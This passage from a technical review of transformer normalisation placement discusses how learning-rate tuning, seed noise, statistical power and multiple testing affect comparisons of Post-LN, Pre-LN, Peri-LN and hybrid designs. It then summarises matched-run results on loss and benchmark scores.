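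A tuning rule can evidently create a trend with model size that the designs themselves don't cause. The same could happen with normalisation placement. If the best learning rate fell faster with model size for Post-LN than for Pre-LN, using one rule for both would make Post-LN look progressively worse as the models grew.

Qiu and colleagues also explain why speedups are so sensitive to tuning. When loss falls as a small power $\alpha$ of compute, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a much larger relative change in compute:

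$$\frac{dC}{C}=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

Some estimates put $\alpha$ as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. Converting a placement study's loss difference into "compute saved" magnifies any tuning error in the same way.

A comparison can be unfair even when both models get the same number of tuning runs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) simulated tuning AdamW with 20 trials in each of two reasonable search spaces, one inside the other, and the choice of space alone changed the results. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) reproduced a published ranking of optimisers, then reversed or erased it by widening the search.

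Comparisons of architectures are just as vulnerable. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) tuned several recurrent networks with a large automatic search and found that the older, standard LSTM beat newer designs that had supposedly surpassed it. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compared a hierarchical model with a simpler one. The simpler model was ahead by 0.199 when both used the same standard settings, but the hierarchical model was ahead by 0.235 after each was tuned over eight configurations. The paper treats this as evidence of a structural advantage. However, the search used one seed, and the hierarchical model did best at the highest learning rate tried, so its best learning rate may be higher still.

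### Which question each rule answers

A fixed recipe is the right choice for studying what a norm does during training. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) uses one to train 48-layer models of about 180 million parameters that match in everything except norm placement. Its runs cover maximum learning rates from 0.0006 to 0.0018. Giving Post-LN a lower learning rate than Pre-LN might prevent the collapse being studied, and any difference in the gradients could then come from either the placement or the learning rate.

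A fixed recipe also tests whether a design works as a drop-in replacement. Li, Han and colleagues say that their design, SiameseNorm, improves on Pre-LN under ordinary Pre-LN recipes, without tuning for the new architecture. Training both with a Pre-LN recipe is a fair test of that claim, but if SiameseNorm lost, nobody would know whether it could have won with better settings.

Tuning the learning rate separately for each design suits someone choosing a normalisation placement for an expensive model, because they would not knowingly train that model at a learning rate chosen for a different design.

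Deciding when to stop searching is difficult. Researchers can fix the number of runs and the search ranges in advance, and publish both. They can also report the best loss after 4, 16 and 64 configurations, rather than only the best at the end. If Pre-LN leads after 4 and Post-LN leads after 64, readers can see that Post-LN is harder to tune but better when tuned, and can choose based on how many configurations they can try. The 2017 study of recurrent networks similarly recommended that researchers report when a model performs well only within a narrow range of settings.

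A small study of placement can largely avoid this choice by training both models over the same grid of learning rates. With five rates, each double the last, ten runs give both the shared-rate and the tuned comparison. If either model does best at the lowest or highest rate, the researcher should extend the grid for both. The lowest of five losses is also partly luck, so each model should be rerun at its best rate with new seeds. *KiteNorm* did this twice for each design.

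## How large must a difference be before it counts?

Training the same model again with a new seed changes its score. The spread of scores among such runs is the noise floor. If two placements differ by less than that spread, chance could explain the difference. Many comparisons of architectures train each design only once, so they have no noise floor to judge the difference by.

### Where the variation comes from

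The initial weights are random, so each seed starts training from a different point. Researchers measure the effect by training several models with different initial weights on the same data in the same order. Abu Ayyash (2026) did this in *Three-Phase Transformer* with five models of 5.5 million parameters. Their perplexities ranged from 13.79 to 13.90, with a standard deviation of 0.046.

Data order also affects the result, because each batch changes the weights that the next batch updates. To measure this effect, researchers keep the initial weights fixed and reshuffle the data. Varying both the initial weights and the data order gives the combined spread. If the two effects are independent, their variances add.

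Rounding is a subtler source of variation between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and training can amplify the resulting differences. Rerunning the same seed measures this effect. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1.2-billion-parameter run on other hardware in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. Average accuracy over 12 benchmarks changed by only 0.0001, but accuracy on individual benchmarks changed by up to 0.025. The close match in the average is probably partly luck.

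Finally, a test set is only a sample of the questions somebody could have asked. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of a model's accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. Comparing two models is more precise when both answer the same questions, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one model is right on a fraction $q$ of the $n$ questions, and the two accuracies are similar, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{q/n}$. With $q$ at 20%, that is 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for models tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions. Extra seeds don't make up for a small test set, because they don't show whether the result would hold on other questions.

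### How much a seed changes a model

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated runs. It covers five sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten seeds, the original and nine new ones. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, and each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

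Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but the seeds often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at around 0.5. On four-option questions, with answers spread evenly over the options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds of one model choose different answers to about three questions in eight.

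Two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers whose loss spiked during training and whose accuracy dropped. Someone who picked three of the ten seeds at that size would have a 47% chance of missing both outliers and so underestimating the noise floor. The problem was visible in statistics of the weights long before it showed up in accuracy, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably, so stopping bad runs early would save little compute.

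*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less reassuring results. Across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when only the initial weights changed. HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and perplexity on Wikipedia text were relatively stable. The two findings are compatible because the variation in accuracy between seeds can be small compared with the gap between a 70-million- and a 410-million-parameter model, but still larger than the effect of changing normalisation placement.

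A noise floor measured at one model size may not apply to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models that differed only in seed. The predictions first converged, then diverged sharply. They later converged again in larger models, but not in the smallest ones. Researchers should therefore measure the noise floor at the model size and training length they use for the comparison.

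### Which benchmarks can separate small models

Some benchmarks are so noisy at small sizes that they can't distinguish even quite different models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this for 30 benchmarks with the ratio

$$\text{signal-to-noise}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{\mathrm{SD}(\text{last checkpoints})\,/\,\bar m}$$

The numerator is the gap between the best and worst scores among 25 models, each trained on a different dataset, divided by their mean score. The denominator is the spread of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's mean score.

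Comparing checkpoints from one run takes less compute than training with several seeds, so Heineman and colleagues tested whether checkpoint noise could stand in for seed noise. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with both kinds of seed noise ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86), so it is a good way to identify noisy benchmarks. But correlated noise levels can still differ in size, so checkpoint noise can't replace a measured noise floor when judging a small difference.

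They also compared two ways of scoring. Accuracy counts correct answers, while bits per byte measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The last two columns show how often results from 150-million-parameter models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as results from 1-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same ranking, accuracy | Same ranking, bits per byte |
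|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

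On the two maths benchmarks, ranking small models by accuracy was no better than chance. A small model solves almost none of the problems, so its accuracy depends on a few lucky answers. The probability it assigns to the correct answer still varies smoothly, which is why bits per byte, which is calculated from that probability, works much better.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints helped a little. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the 60-million-parameter models and the larger ones, the average over all 30 tasks ranked 71.3% of pairs correctly, up from 68.9%. Adding more questions had diminishing returns, and 16 selected MMLU subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the whole benchmark.

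These ratios are too high for a study of placement. Their noise estimates still apply, but their signal comes from differences between the effects of 25 datasets, which are probably far larger than the difference between two placements. A benchmark can therefore separate the datasets easily and still fail to detect a change in norm placement.

### A lead that changed sign

Abu Ayyash's architecture divides the residual stream into $N$ equal groups of channels and rotates each group by a different angle. With 123 million parameters and seed 42, three groups gave a perplexity of 16.06 and one group gave 16.17. The three-group model was ahead at all 30 evaluations during training, but these all came from the same two runs, so a lucky start could have put it ahead every time.

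Abu Ayyash then trained two more seeds of each.

| Seed | Three groups | One group | Three minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | +0.13 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | +0.21 |

The one-group model had the lower perplexity with both new seeds and on average. The mean difference was 0.08 with a standard error of 0.09, and Abu Ayyash concluded that the two versions are statistically indistinguishable. Seed 42 happened to give the best of the three results for one version and the worst for the other.

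The reversal concerns the number of groups and does not settle the paper's larger result, a fall in perplexity from 17.31 for a standard model to 16.06 for the new one. That comparison still has only one run of the standard model. If the standard model varies as much as the new one, the gap is about nine times the expected noise and chance is an unlikely explanation, but confirming that assumption requires running the standard model with more seeds.

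### How many seeds are enough

If scores from repeated runs of a design have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, because both runs contribute noise. Zhao and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter baseline with three seeds and got average accuracies of 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, so $\sigma$ is about 0.0021. Two single runs of the same design would typically differ by about 0.003, and a gap of 0.005 would not be very surprising.

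To detect a true gain of $\delta$, each design needs about

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the probability of detecting the gain if it is real, at 80%. For a gain of 0.005, the formula gives 3 seeds per design, and for 0.002 it gives 17. It treats $\sigma$ as known. A t-test, which allows for having estimated $\sigma$ from the same runs, needs about 4 and 18.

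Large differences can be detected with fewer seeds. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text, with five 400-million-parameter models for each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations below 0.004, and every model in the higher-scoring group beat every model in the other. If the two methods were equally good, two groups of five would separate this completely, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. Two groups of three would do so 10% of the time, so complete separation with three seeds per design is weaker evidence than it looks.

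The bigger difficulty is that three runs say very little about $\sigma$ itself. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{7.38}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{2}{0.0506}}$$

where $s$ is the estimate. That is about half to six times the estimate, or 0.0011 to 0.0131 here. Since the number of seeds grows with $\sigma^2$, detecting a gain of 0.005 could take anything from one seed per design to more than a hundred.

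This uncertainty also makes it unreliable to follow the common practice of training a new design once and calling it different if it lies two standard deviations from the baseline's mean. When the mean and standard deviation both come from three runs, the correct threshold at the 5% level is about five standard deviations. In this example, a single new run would have to differ from the baseline's mean by 0.010.

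A placement study can estimate its noise floor much better, without extra runs, by pooling the spread between seeds across designs. If three designs have similar spreads and three seeds each, the pooled estimate has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 2.2 times its value. But pooling is wrong if one design is much less stable than the others, which is a real possibility with Post-LN.

### When pairing seeds helps

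In a paired comparison, both designs use the same initial weights and data order for each seed, and the researcher analyses the differences within pairs. If the scores within a pair have correlation $\rho$, the difference has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Pairing halves the number of seeds needed if the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, at least when there are many seeds. It doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and if the correlation is negative, the differences between paired runs vary more than those between unrelated runs.

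*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves a language model. At 3 billion parameters, the three baseline models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on ten benchmarks, and the warm-up added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the matching seeds. Pairing the runs by seed reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 0.31 to about 0.12. On a test of grammar, however, the effect changed sign between seeds of the same models, so the noise floor has to be estimated separately for each outcome.

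The same technique looks much less dependable in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which repeats each setup three times in several languages. Results varied unexpectedly between runs, and only one setup brought consistent gains with 154-million-parameter models. The two studies differ in model size, languages and training data, so the reason they disagree is unclear.

In Abu Ayyash's experiment, pairing made the estimate less precise. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.16, while independent runs with the same spreads would have given 0.12. Three pairs are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but they show no sign of the positive correlation that pairing needs to improve precision.

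Pairing also makes the noise estimate less certain, because the estimate comes from only $n$ differences. With three seeds, a paired analysis gives a narrower interval than an unpaired one only if the correlation between the two placements' results is above about 0.6. With ten, a correlation of 0.14 is enough. Sharing the data order might raise the correlation, but moving a norm changes what the initial weights compute, so a seed that gives better than average results for Pre-LN may not do so for output norm. Researchers can reuse seeds without extra compute and report the correlation they find, but they should choose the analysis before seeing the results, not pick whichever interval is narrower.

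### Testing many things at once

Zhao and colleagues compared 19 modifications with one baseline. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be

$$1-0.95^{19}=62\%$$

The tests share a baseline, so they aren't really independent. An unlucky baseline makes many modifications look good together.

With 19 tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each modification from 5% to 0.26%. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but makes real effects harder to detect. With three seeds per design and the noise floor above, the normal approximation gives an 84% chance of detecting a gain of 0.005 in a single test. The correction reduces that chance to 47%, and raising it to at least 80% requires six seeds per design.

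The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is milder because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Of the 12 modifications that Zhao and colleagues flagged without correction, seven remained significant under Bonferroni and 11 under Benjamini–Hochberg. These counts depend on treating the standard deviation from three runs as exact, so the evidence for the borderline cases is weaker than it appears.

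A study of only four placements can run into the same problem. Comparing three of them with Pre-LN on ten benchmarks takes 30 tests. Making held-out loss the only main outcome reduces the number to three. Researchers can still use the benchmark results to decide what to test next.

### Reporting a null result

A non-significant result can mean that two designs are nearly equal, or that the experiment was too noisy to tell. A confidence interval distinguishes these cases. In Abu Ayyash's comparison of three groups with one, the 95% interval for the difference in loss runs from about −0.02 to +0.03. This interval includes effects as large as the placement differences that Sengupta and Ren and colleagues measured, so the result is inconclusive about whether the number of groups matters.

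Suppose two placements differ by 0.001 in average accuracy and the noise floor is 0.00208, the value at 1.2 billion parameters. The 95% interval runs from −0.0037 to +0.0057 with three seeds per placement, and from −0.0005 to +0.0025 with 17. The difference isn't significant in either case, but only the three-seed interval includes a gain of 0.005. A researcher who had decided beforehand that differences below 0.003 don't matter could report from the 17-seed study that the placements are practically equivalent.

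## What have matched runs found about loss and benchmark scores?

Kim and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of Post-LN, Pre-LN and Peri-LN, and found that Peri-LN did best at every size they tried. In other matched runs, ordinary Post-LN usually does worst, while Peri-LN sometimes beats Pre-LN slightly, sometimes ties with it and in one study loses to it.

### Peri-LN at three sizes

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The two smaller models have 24 blocks and the largest has 32. They trained each placement with five seeds at each size, and every run used 30 billion tokens of filtered web text in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

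The learning-rate search covered 0.0001 to 0.005. Pre-LN did best with 0.002 at all three sizes, so Kim and colleagues used that rate for both Pre-LN and Peri-LN. Post-LN needed a much lower rate, which they chose separately with a single seed.

The score in the table averages five multiple-choice benchmarks, on which random guessing would give about 37. The loss is measured on C4. The score averages leave out diverged runs.

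| Parameters | Placement | Loss | Average score | Lowest and highest seed | Runs scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | Post-LN | 7.46 | 42.45 | 42.1 to 42.9 | 5 |
| 400 million | Pre-LN | 3.43 | 49.69 | 48.6 to 51.3 | 3 |
| 400 million | Peri-LN | 3.34 | 51.57 | 51.2 to 51.9 | 5 |
| 1.5 billion | Post-LN | 5.38 | 45.49 | 45.0 to 45.9 | 4 |
| 1.5 billion | Pre-LN | 3.29 | 53.71 | 52.8 to 55.6 | 5 |
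| 1.5 billion | Peri-LN | 3.18 | 56.55 | 56.3 to 56.8 | 5 |
| 3.2 billion | Post-LN | 4.43 | 46.45 | 43.8 to 47.9 | 5 |
| 3.2 billion | Pre-LN | 3.20 | 56.69 | 55.5 to 57.9 | 2 |
| 3.2 billion | Peri-LN | 3.11 | 58.56 | 58.3 to 58.8 | 5 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter models allow the cleanest comparison of Pre-LN and Peri-LN because all ten runs finished. The worst Peri-LN run beat the best Pre-LN run. At 3.2 billion parameters, all five Peri-LN runs beat the two Pre-LN runs that finished, although those two were 2.4 points apart, more than the 1.9 points between the Pre-LN and Peri-LN averages. Peri-LN scores also varied much less across seeds. At each size, their range was at most 0.7 points, compared with at least 2.4 for Pre-LN.

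Seed 1 gave the best Pre-LN model at all three sizes. With that seed, Peri-LN led by 0.5, 1.2 and 1.0 points, compared with average leads of 1.9, 2.8 and 1.9. So about half or more of the average lead comes from the poor scores of the other Pre-LN runs.

The learning rate may be the cause. If Kim and colleagues chose 0.002 from a sweep with one seed, as they did for Post-LN's rate, they may have picked a rate at which Pre-LN trains successfully only with a lucky seed. But a lower rate might not have helped much, because they saw sudden spikes in Pre-LN's gradients at every learning rate, and extending the warm-up from 10% to 30% of training didn't make the spikes rarer.

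The Peri-LN paper attributes both the better scores and the smaller spread to slower growth of the residual stream. The stream grew exponentially under Pre-LN, whereas Peri-LN's output norms restrain it. On this account, Pre-LN's massive activations cause gradient spikes, which harm some runs and make others fail. By the end of training, Post-LN's gradients shrank as they passed back to the early layers. Peri-LN's gradients were about the same size in every layer.

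The experiment with frozen gains supports part of this explanation, since normalising the sublayer outputs was enough to reduce both the spikes and the loss. But the norm may change more than the stream's growth, so the experiment doesn't show that this growth raises Pre-LN's loss.

### Is Post-LN a poor design, or did it have a poor recipe?

Placement alone probably doesn't explain why the Post-LN models did so badly. At 3.2 billion parameters, Post-LN scored lower than Pre-LN did at 400 million. The 400-million-parameter Post-LN models had a loss of 7.46, or a perplexity of about 1,700, compared with 31 for Pre-LN. The *Mix-LN* experiments counted a perplexity of about 1,400 as divergence, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Kim and colleagues marked none of these five Post-LN runs as diverged, so a run can evidently finish without having trained properly.

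After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of good answers, the 400-million-parameter Post-LN models gained 4.0 points on the same benchmarks and the Pre-LN models gained 0.3. At 3.2 billion parameters, the gains were 2.9 and 0.4. A thousand examples can't teach a model much science or common sense, so pretraining had probably left the Post-LN models badly optimised.

On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, Post-LN trailed Pre-LN by much less in the *SiameseNorm* study than in Kim and colleagues' runs. Kim and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 42.9 with Post-LN and 61.5 with Pre-LN. In the *SiameseNorm* study, Li, Han and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.0004, which scored 67.5 with Post-LN and 70.2 with Pre-LN.

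The number of training steps may be part of the reason. Kim and colleagues' runs took 14,400 steps with large batches, whereas Li, Han and colleagues' took about 95,000. A model that trains stably only with small updates needs many of them, so a short run would particularly disadvantage Post-LN. The *SiameseNorm* models also had QK norm and only 16 blocks, either of which might have made Post-LN easier to train.

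A better recipe removes only part of the deficit. Post-LN still had the higher perplexity in that study, and it was well behind in the 48-layer models of *KiteNorm*, where each design used its own best learning rate. The weakness therefore seems to be real, but Kim and colleagues' results exaggerate it.

### Results that reverse

Ren and colleagues found that Post-LN matches Pre-LN under one way of training and outperforms it under another. Their "post-norm" does mean Post-LN, since their equation normalises the sum.

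Their setting is distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, here the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The student's objective gave a weight of 0.7 to matching the teacher's next-token probabilities and 0.3 to ordinary next-token prediction. The student has nine layers, with 1.85 billion parameters in its blocks.

The learning rate may partly explain why the two placements tie when all nine layers train from the start. Both models used 0.0001, whereas Pre-LN did best at 0.002 for Kim and colleagues and at 0.005 in *KiteNorm*. The student is wider than Kim and colleagues' models, and wider models usually need lower rates, but Ren and colleagues don't report a search for the best rate. Such a search might have improved Pre-LN more than the other placement.

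When the student grew from three layers to six and then nine, Post-LN's final loss was 0.033 lower than Pre-LN's. Pre-LN was slightly ahead at three layers, and Post-LN's advantage appeared only after layers were added. Growing the student also takes more training, since each stage passes over the same 3.11 billion tokens. To check whether the extra training explains the result, Ren and colleagues trained a full-depth Post-LN model on 9.34 billion fresh tokens. Its loss fell to 2.7428, still above the grown model's 2.7330.

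They ran no such control for Pre-LN, so a Pre-LN model trained at full depth for just as long might still beat the grown Post-LN model. Someone who only wants the best student needs that comparison most.

The gap between the grown models comes from one seed, but it reappeared in a variant of the experiment. When the researchers froze each finished block before adding the next, both losses rose by about 0.144, and Post-LN's loss was still 0.033 lower. This is only a partial replication, because the variant used the same seed and the same procedure for the first stage.

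The grown Pre-LN model had also barely learned to use its last three layers. Skipping them raised its loss by 0.02, compared with 2.38 for the grown Post-LN model. The result may therefore reflect Pre-LN's failure to use layers added late more than any general strength of Post-LN.

*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* reports a larger reversal in much smaller models, with four layers and 7.4 million parameters before the modification. The modified layer runs attention once, subtracts the result from the input, and runs a second attention pass on the remainder. It then adds the second pass's output as a correction, scaled by a learned gate. The correction improved perplexity by 6.0% under Pre-LN but worsened it by 9.6% under Post-LN.

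The modification also adds parameters, so the study included an ordinary model widened to about the same size. Widening reduced perplexity from 72.2 to 69.0 under Pre-LN and from 77.2 to 71.8 under Post-LN. Post-LN could evidently benefit from extra parameters, though not from those the modification added.

The paper's explanation is that Post-LN's norm mixes the channels after the gate has set the strength of the correction in each one. This isn't fully convincing, because even under Pre-LN, the attention layer's output matrix mixes the channels before the correction reaches the residual stream. The 9.6% loss could also partly reflect bad tuning or bad luck, since every model used a learning rate of 0.0003 and the Post-LN results come from one seed.

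### Attempts to repair Post-LN

Several designs from 2026 keep a norm on the residual stream and are meant to remove the training problems that come with it. They change more than the norm's position, so their results don't measure the effect of placement alone.

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, enlarge the stream before each addition. Their design, called KEEL, computes

$$x_{l+1}=\mathrm{Norm}\Big(\alpha x_l+F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\big)\Big)$$

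with $\alpha$ equal to the number of sublayers. Each norm then shrinks what the stream already holds by a factor of only $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+1}$, instead of ordinary Post-LN's $1/\sqrt2$. Over 64 sublayers this compounds to 0.99, so both the signal and its gradient survive. The price is that the sublayers start with little influence. In this calculation, all 64 together supply less than 2% of the stream's final variance before training.

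Chen and Wei report that KEEL trained with more than 1,000 sublayers and beat Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024.

SiameseNorm, the design by Li, Han and colleagues, keeps two residual streams and adds each sublayer's output $O$ to both:

$$O=F\big(X+\mathrm{Norm}(Y)\big),\qquad X\leftarrow\mathrm{Norm}(X+O),\qquad Y\leftarrow Y+O$$

The $X$ stream behaves like Post-LN and the $Y$ stream like Pre-LN, so gradients always have one path without norms. In practice the design also normalises the combined input and shrinks what each deeper layer adds to $X$. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, its best perplexity was 10.43, compared with 10.84 for Pre-LN.

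The second stream explains only about half of that improvement. The language models use HybridNorm rather than plain Post-LN for the $X$ stream, and HybridNorm with the same shrinking had already reached 10.65 with one stream. A version that combined plain Post-LN with Pre-LN improved on Pre-LN by 0.12 to 0.18, depending on the learning rate.

The benchmark gains are also uneven. At the highest learning rate, SiameseNorm led Pre-LN by 2.7 points on average over seven tests, but more than half of that lead came from one arithmetic test. After 350 billion tokens, the lead was 1.5 points.

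*SpanNorm* (2026) introduces another design of this kind and reports average gains of 1.0 to 2.5 points in dense models with 740 million to 5 billion parameters. Ordinary Post-LN failed to converge in its experiments.

These designs look less impressive when another group tests them. *KORMo* (2025), a project to build an open Korean and English model, compared Pre-LN with Mix-LN, the earlier hybrid with Post-LN in its first layers. In 1.33-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion English tokens, Mix-LN averaged 41.28 over nine benchmark scores and Pre-LN averaged 43.38. Each figure appears to come from one run, so noise could explain some of the gap, but Mix-LN also scored 2.7 points lower on HellaSwag, one of the less noisy benchmarks. The project chose Pre-LN for its 10.8-billion-parameter model but warned that Mix-LN might do better at larger sizes.

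*KORMo* used Post-LN in the first eighth of the layers, half the share used in Mix-LN's own experiments, so it didn't replicate them exactly. But Mix-LN also did worse in *KiteNorm*, and other designs have had similar results. The last column shows results at the best learning rate tried for each design, except in the *KORMo* comparison, which used one training recipe.

| Design | Result in its own paper | Result in another group's runs |
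|---|---|---|
| Mix-LN | beat Pre-LN at four sizes | average score 41.28 against 43.38 for Pre-LN (*KORMo*); perplexity 22.01 against 20.24 (*KiteNorm*) |
| KEEL | beat Pre-LN from 64 to 1,024 sublayers | perplexity 20.32 against 20.24 (*KiteNorm*) |
| SpanNorm | average scores up by 1.0 to 2.5 points | perplexity 10.86 against 10.84 (Li, Han and colleagues) |
| Peri-LN | beat Pre-LN at three sizes | perplexity 10.84 against 10.84 (Li, Han and colleagues); 21.37 against 20.24 (*KiteNorm*) |

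None of the four beat Pre-LN in the outside tests. KEEL and SpanNorm came close enough to call ties, and the results from KEEL's three seeds overlap with Pre-LN's. This resembles the history of optimisers, whose inventors tuned their own methods better than the standard one. But a group testing a competitor's design may also miss a detail that makes it work. KiteNorm and SiameseNorm have won only in their own papers so far, and need outside tests too.

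### The studies side by side

The remaining matched result on Peri-LN comes from *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026), which tested models without feed-forward sublayers. Adding an output norm to the 20-layer Pre-LN model, which makes it a Peri-LN model, lowered the loss from 2.1343 to 2.1251, a larger improvement than any other component change produced.

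The improvement of 0.009 is suggestive but not certain. It is six times the reported noise floor of 0.0015, but that floor comes from two equivalent versions of RMSNorm trained with the same seed, so it leaves out the variation between seeds. Three seeds of the baseline, trained for longer, had a standard deviation of 0.0028. With that much variation, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.004.

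The last column of the next table gives each result as a difference in loss from Pre-LN, in nats per token, so a negative number means the other placement had lower loss. Where a study reports perplexity, the difference is the natural logarithm of the other placement's perplexity divided by Pre-LN's.

| Study | Model | Training tokens | Seeds | Learning rate | Difference from Pre-LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
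| Kim and colleagues | 400 million to 3.2 billion | 30 billion | 5 | shared by Pre-LN and Peri-LN, lower for Post-LN | Post-LN +1.23 to +4.03; Peri-LN −0.09 to −0.11 |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 1.3 billion, 16 layers | 100 billion | 1 | best of those tried for each | Post-LN +0.15; Peri-LN 0.00 |
| *KiteNorm* | 48 layers | 20 per parameter | 3 | best for each | Post-LN +0.20; Peri-LN +0.05 |
| Ren and colleagues | 9 layers, distillation | 3.1 billion, three passes if grown | 1 | shared | Post-LN 0.00; Post-LN −0.03 if grown |
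| *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* | 7.4 million, 4 layers | 10 million, 15 passes | 2 for Pre-LN, 1 for Post-LN | shared | Post-LN +0.07 |
| Ndubuaku and colleagues | 24 million, attention only | not stated | 1 | tuned for Pre-LN | Peri-LN −0.01 |
| *KORMo* | 1.33 billion, 16 layers | 60 billion | 1 | shared | Mix-LN 2.1 points lower in average score |

Post-LN never beats Pre-LN in these studies when all the layers train from the start. The tuned comparison by Lourie and colleagues, at 4 million to 134 million parameters, had the same result. Depth probably explains some of the variation in Post-LN's deficit, which is close to zero with 9 layers, 0.15 with 16 and 0.20 with 48. The four-layer models do not fit this pattern, with a deficit of 0.07, but their learning rate was not tuned.

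The disagreement about Peri-LN is harder to attribute to noise. At 1.5 billion parameters, all five of Kim and colleagues' Peri-LN seeds beat all five Pre-LN seeds, while in *KiteNorm* the worst of three Pre-LN seeds (20.34) beat the best Peri-LN seed (21.37). The two studies also disagree on variation between seeds, which was larger for Peri-LN than for Pre-LN in *KiteNorm*.

One plausible explanation is that Peri-LN helps most when Pre-LN is unstable. Peri-LN had a clear lead in Kim and colleagues' study, where a third of the Pre-LN runs diverged. It had no lead in Li, Han and colleagues' study, where Pre-LN trained without trouble at all three learning rates tested. Li, Han and colleagues' models had QK norm, as did those of Ndubuaku and colleagues and of Sengupta, who found small benefits of 0.009 and 0.019. Kim and colleagues' Pre-LN models followed Llama 3, which has no QK norm. If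 QK norm already prevents most of the instability, the output norm has less instability to prevent.

That wouldn't explain why Peri-LN was worse than Pre-LN in *KiteNorm*, but initialisation might. The paper's Pre-LN baseline uses GPT-2's initialisation, which in a 48-layer model scales each sublayer's initial output down to about a tenth of its usual size. Peri-LN's output norm cancels this scaling, so all 96 sublayers add full-sized vectors from the first step. Training Peri-LN with its output gains initially set to 0.1 would test this explanation with little compute.

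Almost none of these comparisons include output norm, the placement used in Olmo 2 and 3. Kim and colleagues compared the Olmo 2 design with Peri-LN and found similar loss and stability at all three sizes, with a slight advantage for Peri-LN at the two smaller ones. But the Olmo 2 design also includes QK norm, so the two models differ in more than placement.

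## What have matched runs found about activations and attention inside the model?

Normalisation placement changes a model's internals far more than its loss. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The largest activation was 3,818 under Pre-LN and 520 under Peri-LN, but attention sinks were almost equally common in both. Massive activations and attention sinks tend to occur together in published models, often at the same token, so it took controlled runs to show that massive activations can shrink while attention sinks remain about as common.

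### How a Pre-LN model makes a massive activation

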